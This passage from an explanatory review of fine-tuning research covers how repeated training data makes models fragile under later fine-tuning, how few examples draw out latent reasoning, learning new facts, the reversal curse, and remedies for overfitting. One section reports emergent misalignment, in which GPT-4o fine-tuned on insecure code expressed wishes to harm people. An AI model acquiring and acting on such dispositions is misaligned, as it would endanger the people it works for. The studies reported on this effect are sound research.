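| Drilled model | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, first run | 36.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, another 579 solutions | 12.6 | 88.6 |
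| Qwen3.5-9B, second run | 61.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B, third run | 48.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-120b's solutions | 59.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.3 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.2 | 40.0 |

The drilled model lost more every time, and again on a variant of the arithmetic game Countdown. But the size of the effect varied almost fivefold between sets of problems, from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the instruction stress test. Nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted this variation. The set with the smallest loss in that test had one of the largest in the answer-only test, so a model's fragility also depends on what the later training contains.

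The results for the two other models are harder to interpret, because the instruction stress test also harmed models that had not been trained on repeated data. The untrained 35B model fell from 96.0% to 48.1%, although the version trained once fell only to 91.0%. Both models also became fragile sooner. After 3.3 passes, the 35B model lost 16.6 points in the answer-only test and Nemotron lost 25.8 points in the instruction test.

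### Larger matrices, larger updates

Sheikh's explanation concerns *B* and *A*, the two matrices whose product LoRA adds to a weight matrix. When an update changes them by Δ*B* and Δ*A*, the product changes by about

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A$$

The Adam optimiser takes steps of similar size for every parameter, so Δ*A* and Δ*B* are about equally large in all the models. Each step therefore changes the weights more when *A* and *B* are already large.

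After fine-tuning, *B* was about twice as large in the drilled adapter as in the once-trained one. After five updates in the instruction stress test, the drilled model's weights had moved 2.4 times as far as the once-trained model's. Sheikh can only guess that repetition enlarges *B* because the same texts may produce similar gradients on every pass, which add up, while the gradients of different texts partly cancel.

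Growing confidence alone doesn't explain the damage. Sheikh trained another model on solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the base model's most likely choices, and showed it each solution once. By one measure, its predictions moved three quarters as far from the base model's as the drilled model's did. It still solved 95.0% of the problems after the instruction stress test and 92.4% after the answer-only test.

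The explanation doesn't account for two results. At the original learning rate, the drilled model's extra loss barely changed between 20 updates and a full epoch, even though its weights kept changing. Among models drilled for about eight passes, the weights had changed by similar amounts before the later training, yet the models lost from 12 to 62 points in the instruction stress test.

### Merging the adapter

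If large adapter matrices amplify later updates, starting with new ones should reduce the damage. Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and trained a new adapter on the same instructions for one epoch. The drilled model went from 95.7% to 96.2% and lost no more than the once-trained model. Training all the merged weights for one epoch also did little harm.

The merge required different training software, but the change of software did not protect the model. When Sheikh continued training the old adapter in the new software, accuracy still fell by 6.7 points. People who download a model with its adapter already merged are therefore probably safe from this problem in ordinary fine-tuning.

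A new adapter didn't remove all the fragility. In the instruction stress test, the drilled model fell to 86.4%, while the other two lost nothing. This is a single run, but it suggests that the merged weights are somewhat fragile themselves. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible parallel in small models. The longer they were pretrained, the more harm a random weight change of a fixed size did, although that effect came from longer pretraining rather than repetition.

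### Suppressed, not erased

After the answer-only stress test, about half of the drilled model's responses stopped within 100 tokens. Sheikh added the word "Wait" to make the model continue when a response ended early or had no marked answer. This recovered 41% of the model's extra loss after the instruction stress test but only 6.5% after the answer-only test.

Retraining worked far better. Five updates on 160 new worked solutions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9% after the instruction test and from 22.5% to 92.8% after the answer-only test. The same training hardly changed the once-trained model, so the solutions were restoring a skill rather than teaching one. Twenty updates on reasoned answers to prompts with almost no mathematics worked about as well. The model must still have had the mathematical ability, and the later training had suppressed the habit of reasoning that used it.

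An ordinary accuracy test would have hidden most of the difference between the models. After the instruction stress test, none of the first-run 9B models opened its reasoning block unprompted, and the drilled and once-trained models were only 9.7 points apart. With the block opened for them, the gap was 35.4 points. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on data without written reasoning can quickly stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that final-answer scores largely do not reflect the change.

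### Remedies

Using a new solution each time a problem was repeated prevented the damage in every test that continued training the 9B model's adapter. This method requires up to eight correct solutions per problem, which are easy to sample when the model can already solve the problems.

Another remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier training data into the later training. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch with the drilled model's original solutions. Over 60 updates on instructions at the original learning rate, this cut the model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the stress tests, replay reduced the damage but didn't fully prevent it. The drilled model kept 91.5% accuracy instead of 59.3% after the instruction test, and 55.8% instead of 22.5% after the answer-only test.

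### A skill the base model lacked

These results concern a skill the base model already had. Sheikh also taught the 9B model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it could do only 0.2% of the time before training.

| Model | After learning | After 60 updates on instructions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 11.3 |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 15.5 |
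| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 19.4 |

Here repetition caused harm during learning, and the new skill was fragile regardless of how the model had learned it. The model trained on fresh solutions lost the most, and the instruction stress test eliminated the skill in all three models.

It remains unclear whether repetition makes real gains from fine-tuning fragile. The base model already had little room to improve in mathematics, so fine-tuning affected when it reasoned more than how well it reasoned. Sheikh tried to study a model with more to gain, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its accuracy fell during the reasoning training. One epoch of instruction training then cut accuracy from 69.6% to 25.3% even in the version that had skipped the reasoning training, so the test provided no evidence about repetition.

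The study also has a single author, and no other group has repeated it. Sheikh registered 87 predictions before running the experiments, and 24 failed. One of the failed predictions was that the drilled model would still lose at least five more points than the once-trained model after an epoch with a new adapter. The central predictions were that the drilled model would lose more and that the fresh-solution model would not. These held in mathematics whenever later training continued the 9B model's adapter.

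### Repetition and forgotten facts

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, training a new adapter for each fact and merging it before training the next. When they taught every fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up able to answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

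In a further experiment, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repetition or varied examples at each stage. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 points, but using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition therefore made the later training more destructive, rather than making the first fact easier to forget.

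This is consistent with Sheikh's main result, because merging each adapter removes the condition under which the drilled model was most fragile. It also fits Sheikh's emphasis on the size of updates, since training on a repeated statement changed the weights more than training on varied examples. The model partly retained the facts it had forgotten. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained.

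Other studies confirm that equal performance right after training can be followed by unequal retention when the model is trained again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models from scratch and mixed some of the data for later specialised training into pretraining. This barely changed the loss right after specialised training, but the models retained more when fine-tuned on another subject. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts edited into GPT-2 XL survived later fine-tuning less well than facts it already knew.

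### Less to gain from reinforcement learning

More epochs of supervised fine-tuning can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that training for up to eight epochs gave better mathematics scores than training for two, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. For a 12B Mistral model, the score before reinforcement learning kept rising for up to four epochs, while the score afterwards levelled off at two epochs. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared one to five epochs for a model that navigates screens, and the one-epoch version earned the highest final reward.

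In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4B model after 2 and 32 epochs of fine-tuning. It scored almost the same on MATH-500 (15.2% and 15.8%), but the 32-epoch version was far more confident in its next tokens and improved less with reinforcement learning. Its weights also moved less during that training, whereas those of Sheikh's drilled models moved too far. The problem was resistance to new learning rather than loss of an old skill. The researchers improved later results by moving the weights partway back towards the base model and resetting the neurons most responsible for the overconfidence.

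None of these comparisons isolates the effect of repetition, because more epochs also meant more updates. *EvoLM* found that the gains from reinforcement learning shrank with more epochs, but also with more unique examples, each seen once, so some of the effect must come from the amount of fine-tuning. Moderate repetition can even help. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

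Kang and colleagues found that held-out loss helped predict how much a fine-tuned model would still gain from reinforcement learning. It is a poor guide to accuracy right after fine-tuning. But if two fine-tuned models have similar accuracy, the one with lower held-out loss is probably the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

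## Does a model need more data to learn something new than to use what it knows?

Usually it does. About a thousand worked solutions can be enough to make a model use mathematical skills it acquired in pretraining. When a model is learning a new fact, varied wording matters more than the number of examples, because a model trained on only one wording can often recite the fact but not answer questions about it. Memorising many unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at recalling familiar ones.

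### Telling an old skill from a new one

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or draw out one that the pretrained model already had but seldom used when prompted. Test scores rise in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

The most direct way to check whether a model already has an ability is to test it before fine-tuning, with several prompts and many attempts at each question. If it beats chance, it must have some of the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, since a better prompt might have worked. Researchers can also fine-tune two differently pretrained models on the same data. If the data alone taught the skill, both models should learn it about equally well. A third option is to use material the model is very unlikely to have seen in pretraining, such as invented facts or the base-7 multiplication in Sheikh's experiments.

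### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights and some instruction training, on small sets of long worked solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 solutions written by Google's Gemini and made five passes over them, which took 315 updates. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 solutions and, according to Sheikh, made 15 passes.

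| Test | s1: before | s1: after | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The starting model is the same, but its AIME scores differ by ten points, probably because the teams tested it differently. Muennighoff's team took the model's most probable answer, while Ye's team averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers per problem. On AIME 2024, the s1 model went from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30. It reached 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped reasoning.

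LIMO's best-known figures are a rise from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME and an average gain of 40.5 points over ten tests. Both compare LIMO with a model trained on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection, and that model did worse than the starting model. LIMO's average gain over the starting model was 22.9 points.

Several results suggest that the examples mostly drew out existing ability. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, so the data was a poor source of new mathematics. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 collected solutions, the model solved 16 of the 30 AIME problems, just one more than with the chosen 1,000. The model also learned how to finish a solution. In one run, a 4,096-token limit cut the endings off 74% of the training examples. The resulting model solved only 9 AIME problems and used three times as many tokens.

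Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 solutions. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The newer model was pretrained on more and better mathematical text, which probably explains much of the gap. The two models also differ in their instruction training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of pretraining.

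These small datasets were carefully selected from much larger ones. Ye's team started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that strong models often failed to solve. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the s1 collection gave 11 correct AIME answers, compared with 15 for the selected 1,000. A thousand examples can therefore be enough, but finding the right ones may require a much larger collection.

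Higher scores soon followed. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced the solutions to the same 1,000 questions with new ones written by DeepSeek-R1, and the score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. By May 2025, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) listed models of the same size, trained on larger datasets, that scored up to 73.0% on AIME 2024. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on solutions to about 500,000 problems and reached 82.0% on AIME 2024 and 77.7% on AIME 2025.

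Some of that improvement comes from better teachers. The model that scored 82.0% was trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b. Li and colleagues got 78.5% when they used solutions to the same problems from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1. For the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of teacher changed the score by almost 34 points.

Models trained on larger datasets have since outscored s1, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats its main claim, that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". If the first thousand examples had drawn out everything the model could do, though, half a million more should not have helped so much. The larger datasets may have taught new methods or made the model use old ones more reliably, and we can't tell which from the scores.

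### Facts the model did not know

It is easier to test whether a model knows a fact than whether it has a reasoning skill, because a factual question has a short, definite answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated known from unknown facts before any fine-tuning. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. They recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt, which gave 170 answers per question.

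They placed the facts in four categories:

- highly known: the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts
- maybe known: it was right with some of them
- weakly known: it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was
- unknown: none of the 170 answers was right

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that the model gave more false answers about facts it had not been fine-tuned on.

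The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. They reduced it later, as the model memorised them. After 50 passes the model answered every training question correctly, and its held-out accuracy had fallen further when the training set contained more unknown facts.

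A simple formula describes the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown and the model has already learned all the known facts, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

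In another experiment, each training set contained only one category of fact.

| Training facts | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | −0.5 |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | −0.4 |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | −3.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | −11.7 |

Repeated training on the same facts did little harm if the model already knew them reasonably well, but a lot if it did not. After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the held-out questions it had known best, down from 95.6%. This may help explain why many passes over worked solutions can be so useful. If those solutions mostly use methods the model already has, they are more like the known facts than the unknown ones.

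The best training facts were those the model could recall only some of the time. Fine-tuning on them gave 69.9% accuracy on similar held-out facts, compared with 60.1% for fine-tuning on facts it knew well. So fine-tuning taught the model more than an answer format, even though the model could only have learned the held-out facts in pretraining.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to do so in general. As they predicted, the damage also appeared on seven types of question absent from the training data. Replacing the answers to unknown training facts with "I don't know" largely prevented the damage. The model then declined about four in ten questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, both at its best point and after 50 passes through the training data.

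The study used only one model and short answers, but later work is consistent with its findings. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the names in newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that someone lives in Oslo might then be more likely to name Oslo when asked about other people. Meta also took this research into account when fine-tuning its Llama 3 models, and tried to match the examples to what the models already knew.

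### Why variety matters

A model can memorise a new fact completely and still be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

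With one biography per person, the models could complete the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More repetition did not help, and even a larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times did badly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on test questions |
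|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and order | 96.6% |

Sentence order matters because the model predicts each detail from the text before it. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can predict it from all the earlier details, including the birth date and the university, without connecting it to the person's name alone. A question that mentions only the name then leaves out much of the information the model uses to predict the employer. When the order changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer.

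Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal state at different points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. With five varied biographies per person, it was nearly always right before any of the six details appeared. The same explanation fits the birth date, which always came straight after the name in the single biographies and was the only detail the models could often recall, in 33% of cases.

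Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, but a later study they cite found the same effect in Llama-7B, a pretrained model. It also matches the earlier result for Qwen3-4B, which learned to use a new fact better from 24 different prompts than from one repeated statement.

A small calculation shows how this works for a single fact, such as the birthplace of an invented person. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 100 possible towns and the model starts by giving each a probability of 1%. Its score *z* for the right town is the sum of the weights on the clues in the text, and the town's probability is

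$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+99}$$

Each training statement contains five clues: the person's name and four features of the wording. Every update adds 0.1 × (1 − *p*) to the weight of each clue present. A new question shares only the name with the training statements.

| Training | Probability of the right town in a training statement | Probability in a new question |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, seen once | 1.6% | 1.1% |
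| The same statement, seen 50 times | 95% | 4% |
| 50 different wordings, each seen once | about 50% | 42% |

One update hardly changes anything. With 50 repetitions of one wording, the name and the four features of the wording always appear together, so each ends up with a fifth of the score. The model becomes almost certain of the training statement, so its errors shrink and learning slows down before the name has gained much weight. With 50 different wordings, only the name appears every time, so it gains nearly all the weight. The model then fits its training statements less well but is ten times more likely to answer the new question than after 50 repetitions. Real wordings share some features, so the difference would usually be smaller.

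### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on fifty wordings of a fact may still fail to answer a question that reverses it. For example, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?". Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on text about invented celebrities in which the name always came before the description, and the models could not produce the name from the description.

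Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model was given a description and had to choose the right name from four. Random guessing would score 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. The training data also contained a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The model had learned that names from this group follow descriptions, so it always chose one of them. Its low score therefore reflects this learned pattern as well as a failure to connect the description to the right name.

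When the researchers instead put the whole training set into the prompt, without fine-tuning on it, the model chose the right name almost every time. It could already reverse a statement, but only when the statement was in the prompt, not when it had learned the fact through fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. They also gave it the full training set and asked it to write out what followed from combining each document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these additions brought the celebrity score close to that of the in-context method. The additions all followed from the original sentences, so they contained no new information about the celebrities. But they included the reversed statements that the test required, so the model had not learned to reverse facts by itself.

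The kind of variety therefore has to match the intended use. In another of their datasets, each invented comparison, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", appeared in ten training examples with different opening phrases. Changing the opening doesn't connect the two names in the other direction, and fine-tuning on these examples was less effective for reversed comparisons than putting the statements in the prompt.

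The reversal curse is weaker when the training data contains related facts that help answer the reversed question. Lampinen's team built a network of 110 categories with invented names, modelled on real animals and objects, and described it in 2,200 short documents. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered some reversed questions better than chance. If the text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to connect eagles to birds. Questions about categories that the training data barely described remained hard with every method.

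### Broad changes from narrow data

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational material. The model therefore seems to have responded to the intent the examples implied as well as to the flaws in the code.

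Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. They trained for one pass over 5,400 examples, in batches of 128. They saved each model at regular intervals and looked for the last save at which the model trained on insecure code was not measurably worse than one trained on secure code.

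In the seven affected runs, that point came after 8 to 36 updates, or roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so the broad change needed more training than the narrow skill. The exact points are uncertain because a small change in behaviour could have gone undetected at first.

In a single pass, more examples also means more updates, so this does not show that the broad change needs more unique examples. Training on smaller subsets for the same number of updates would separate the two effects. The size of the weight changes also seems to matter, as one result suggests. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

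*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment and requires at least 4,000 examples from each, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data. This minimum is a sensible precaution rather than a measured threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but concludes that surface features of the data, such as answer length, may explain part of the effect. A quick reversal is therefore weak evidence that the model had kept its old behaviour and that the examples merely brought it back.

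### Drawing the line in advance

The distinction between old and new skills is circular if the only test of whether a model already had a skill is whether a thousand examples were enough to bring it out. LIMO is open to this criticism because Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples are enough when pretraining has encoded the relevant knowledge "comprehensively", but give no way to measure this beforehand. Their comparison of two Qwen models helps, since they chose the models for their different pretraining, but it covers only one pair.

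The best answer comes from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who sorted facts before fine-tuning by how well the model already knew them. These categories predicted which facts the model would learn slowly and which would harm the model most. The sorting also held up on facts outside the training set, where the fine-tuned model never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown questions correctly.

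Their results also suggest that a model can know a fact to different degrees. Weakly known facts did some harm, but much less than unknown ones. Whether a fact was classed as unknown also depended on how many prompts the researchers used to test it. With fewer than ten per question, they mislabelled more known facts as unknown.

Reasoning skills are harder to sort in this way because it is hard to infer a model's reasoning from its final answer. Muennighoff and colleagues took the original Qwen model's most common answer from up to 64 attempts at each problem, and it still scored lower than the fine-tuned model. But this method can miss a correct solution that the model reaches only occasionally. A better test would be to record how often the model solves each problem before fine-tuning and check whether that predicts which problems improve.

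None of these experiments measures how the amount of data needed depends on what the model already knows. To measure this, researchers could fine-tune several versions of a model, each with a different amount of relevant pretraining, on datasets of increasing size. The number of examples each version needs to reach a given accuracy would correspond to the critical data size of small networks. For facts, researchers would also have to vary the number of ways each fact is worded separately from the number of times it is repeated.

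## What delays overfitting, and when should training stop?

A lower learning rate delays overfitting, and mixing general data into the training set can improve results on the target task and protect other abilities. Stronger weight decay, wider spacing between repeats and a partly masked training objective also reduce overfitting, but the evidence for them comes only from pretraining. Fresh examples lower the held-out loss more reliably than extra passes do. No single measurement is enough to decide when to stop, because held-out loss, task accuracy and general abilities usually peak at different times.

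### Smaller and decaying updates

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the model takes longer to fit the training set. In Fu and Zhan's runs, a lower rate delayed overfitting but hardly reduced the minimum held-out loss.

Other abilities benefit more clearly from a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to the same training loss and found that those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Since the loss was the same, the extra damage must have come from how the models reached it.

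If the learning rate is too low, the model learns too little. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a small fixed rate recommended in earlier work severely reduced performance on the new task. The paper proposes FINCH, which uses a low rate on batches with high loss and raises it as the model gets better at predicting the new data.

Most fine-tuning runs instead start with a higher learning rate and let it decay. O'Neill and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both found that long runs did more damage without this decay. The decay has to match the length of the run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is a poor substitute for a shorter run that has finished.

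### Mixing in general data

Developers usually add general data to fine-tuning to stop a model from forgetting what it knew. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that this can also improve performance on the target task. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In some runs they mixed web text into the second stage and shortened the first to keep the total number of updates the same.

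They found that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same held-out loss on instructions, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code. They had already chosen the best learning rate and number of passes for ordinary fine-tuning, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gain.

The method also worked on a larger pretrained model. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human demonstrations of web navigation and reached 32.9% accuracy. Adding general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset did. When they trained a model on 200 million tokens of Basque, adding general text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

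General data may steady the first few updates and make the model less likely to overfit to a few noisy examples. It helps most when pretraining contained little of the target material. In the small models, the benefit disappeared when 75% of the target data had appeared in pretraining.

The main drawback of replay is the extra computation. If a fraction ρ of the updates uses general data, the same number of passes over the target data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many updates, so 25% general data means a third more updates. Replay doesn't require the original pretraining data, since Kotha and Liang substituted public datasets for Llama's. It may also make a higher learning rate safer. *GeRe* (2025) reports that its replay method kept scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fairly high even when the learning rate was raised substantially.

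### Remedies tested only in pretraining

With learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,u$$

where *u* is the change chosen by the optimiser. The usual strength is 0.1. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that this did not stop next-token models from overfitting when data repeated, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, by contrast, Ni and colleagues found that models learned faster with no weight decay at all.

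Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went much further. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and searched for the best learning rate, number of passes and weight decay together. The best decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. Without stronger decay, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million weights. With it, held-out loss kept falling as the models grew:

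$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

Here *N* is the number of weights in billions. Kim and colleagues got an even lower loss by averaging the scores of several independently trained models. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a loss below 3.43, which is what the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size.

The same decay strength has much less effect in fine-tuning because learning rates are lower. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 3.2, each update shrinks the weights by 0.32%. At a typical fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 updates shrink them by about 3% in total, or by 0.1% with the usual decay strength of 0.1. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the pretrained weights towards zero, which could damage existing knowledge. In LoRA, it shrinks only the adapter, which brings the model closer to its pretrained state.

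Another approach is to leave more time between repeats. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose repeating material only when the model has begun to forget it. They measured forgetting by comparing a model's loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. For a model with 100 million weights, most of the advantage on earlier text disappeared after training on another 1 to 5 billion tokens.

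They then trained models of this size on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with different amounts of web text. Scores on the mathematics test MATH500 peaked after about 30 passes over the mathematics when each pass, including the web text, covered 0.85 billion tokens, after 125 passes at 0.95 billion and after 175 at 1.6 billion. Doubling the length of a pass again, to 3.2 billion tokens, brought no clear benefit.

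The results do not isolate spacing, because longer cycles also contained more web text. A mixture with only 6% web text did far better than mathematics alone, although it hardly changed the spacing. Zuo and colleagues used the same cycle length for all the material, so choosing individual examples by how well the model has memorised them remains a proposal. The intervals would also be impractical for small fine-tuning sets. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would need about 2,000 times as much other text to put a billion tokens between repeats.

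A partly masked objective changes what the model has to predict. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, combined ordinary next-token loss with the loss from filling in randomly hidden tokens:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{next}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{masked}}$$

The hidden tokens change on every pass, so the model gets a different problem from the same text each time. All the models had 470 million weights and trained on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats. The table gives the average score on nine tests, where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 means all correct.

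| Passes over the data | Next-token objective only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 |

At 128 passes, the best combination used the next-token objective for the equivalent of only 16 passes. The finished model can still generate text in the ordinary way without extra computation. But the combined objective did not make up for a lack of unique text, since one pass over fresh data still gave much better results. Fine-tuning might also benefit less, because a model pretrained only to predict the next token would first have to learn to fill in gaps.

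### Does LoRA delay overfitting?

The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA delays overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning both overfitted after about two passes, while Ruan and colleagues found that perplexity rose less with LoRA. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some studies found LoRA prone to overfitting, contrary to earlier views. It also describes attempts to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training.

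*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA, using high-rank adapters, with full fine-tuning in separate runs of 1 to 16 epochs, and found that the method that peaked first depended on the subject. On mathematics, full fine-tuning reached its best accuracy, 64.2%, after four epochs, and LoRA reached its best, 63.4%, after eight. On programming, LoRA peaked at 49.8% after four epochs, and full fine-tuning at 49.7% after eight. A later peak can mean slower learning rather than delayed overfitting. *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that LoRA needed more training tasks before it could generalise to new ones, and that its results were unstable with few tasks.

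Learning rates probably account for some of the disagreement. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, notes that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a negligible difference. The separately chosen rate raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points and made its results vary much less between runs.

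LoRA may therefore limit how far a model moves from its pretrained state, but it doesn't reliably allow more passes before overfitting.

### Why reinforcement learning can reuse one problem

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers each time it returns to a problem. A program checks the results and gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version of the widely used method GRPO, the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average for its group of *n* answers:

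$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

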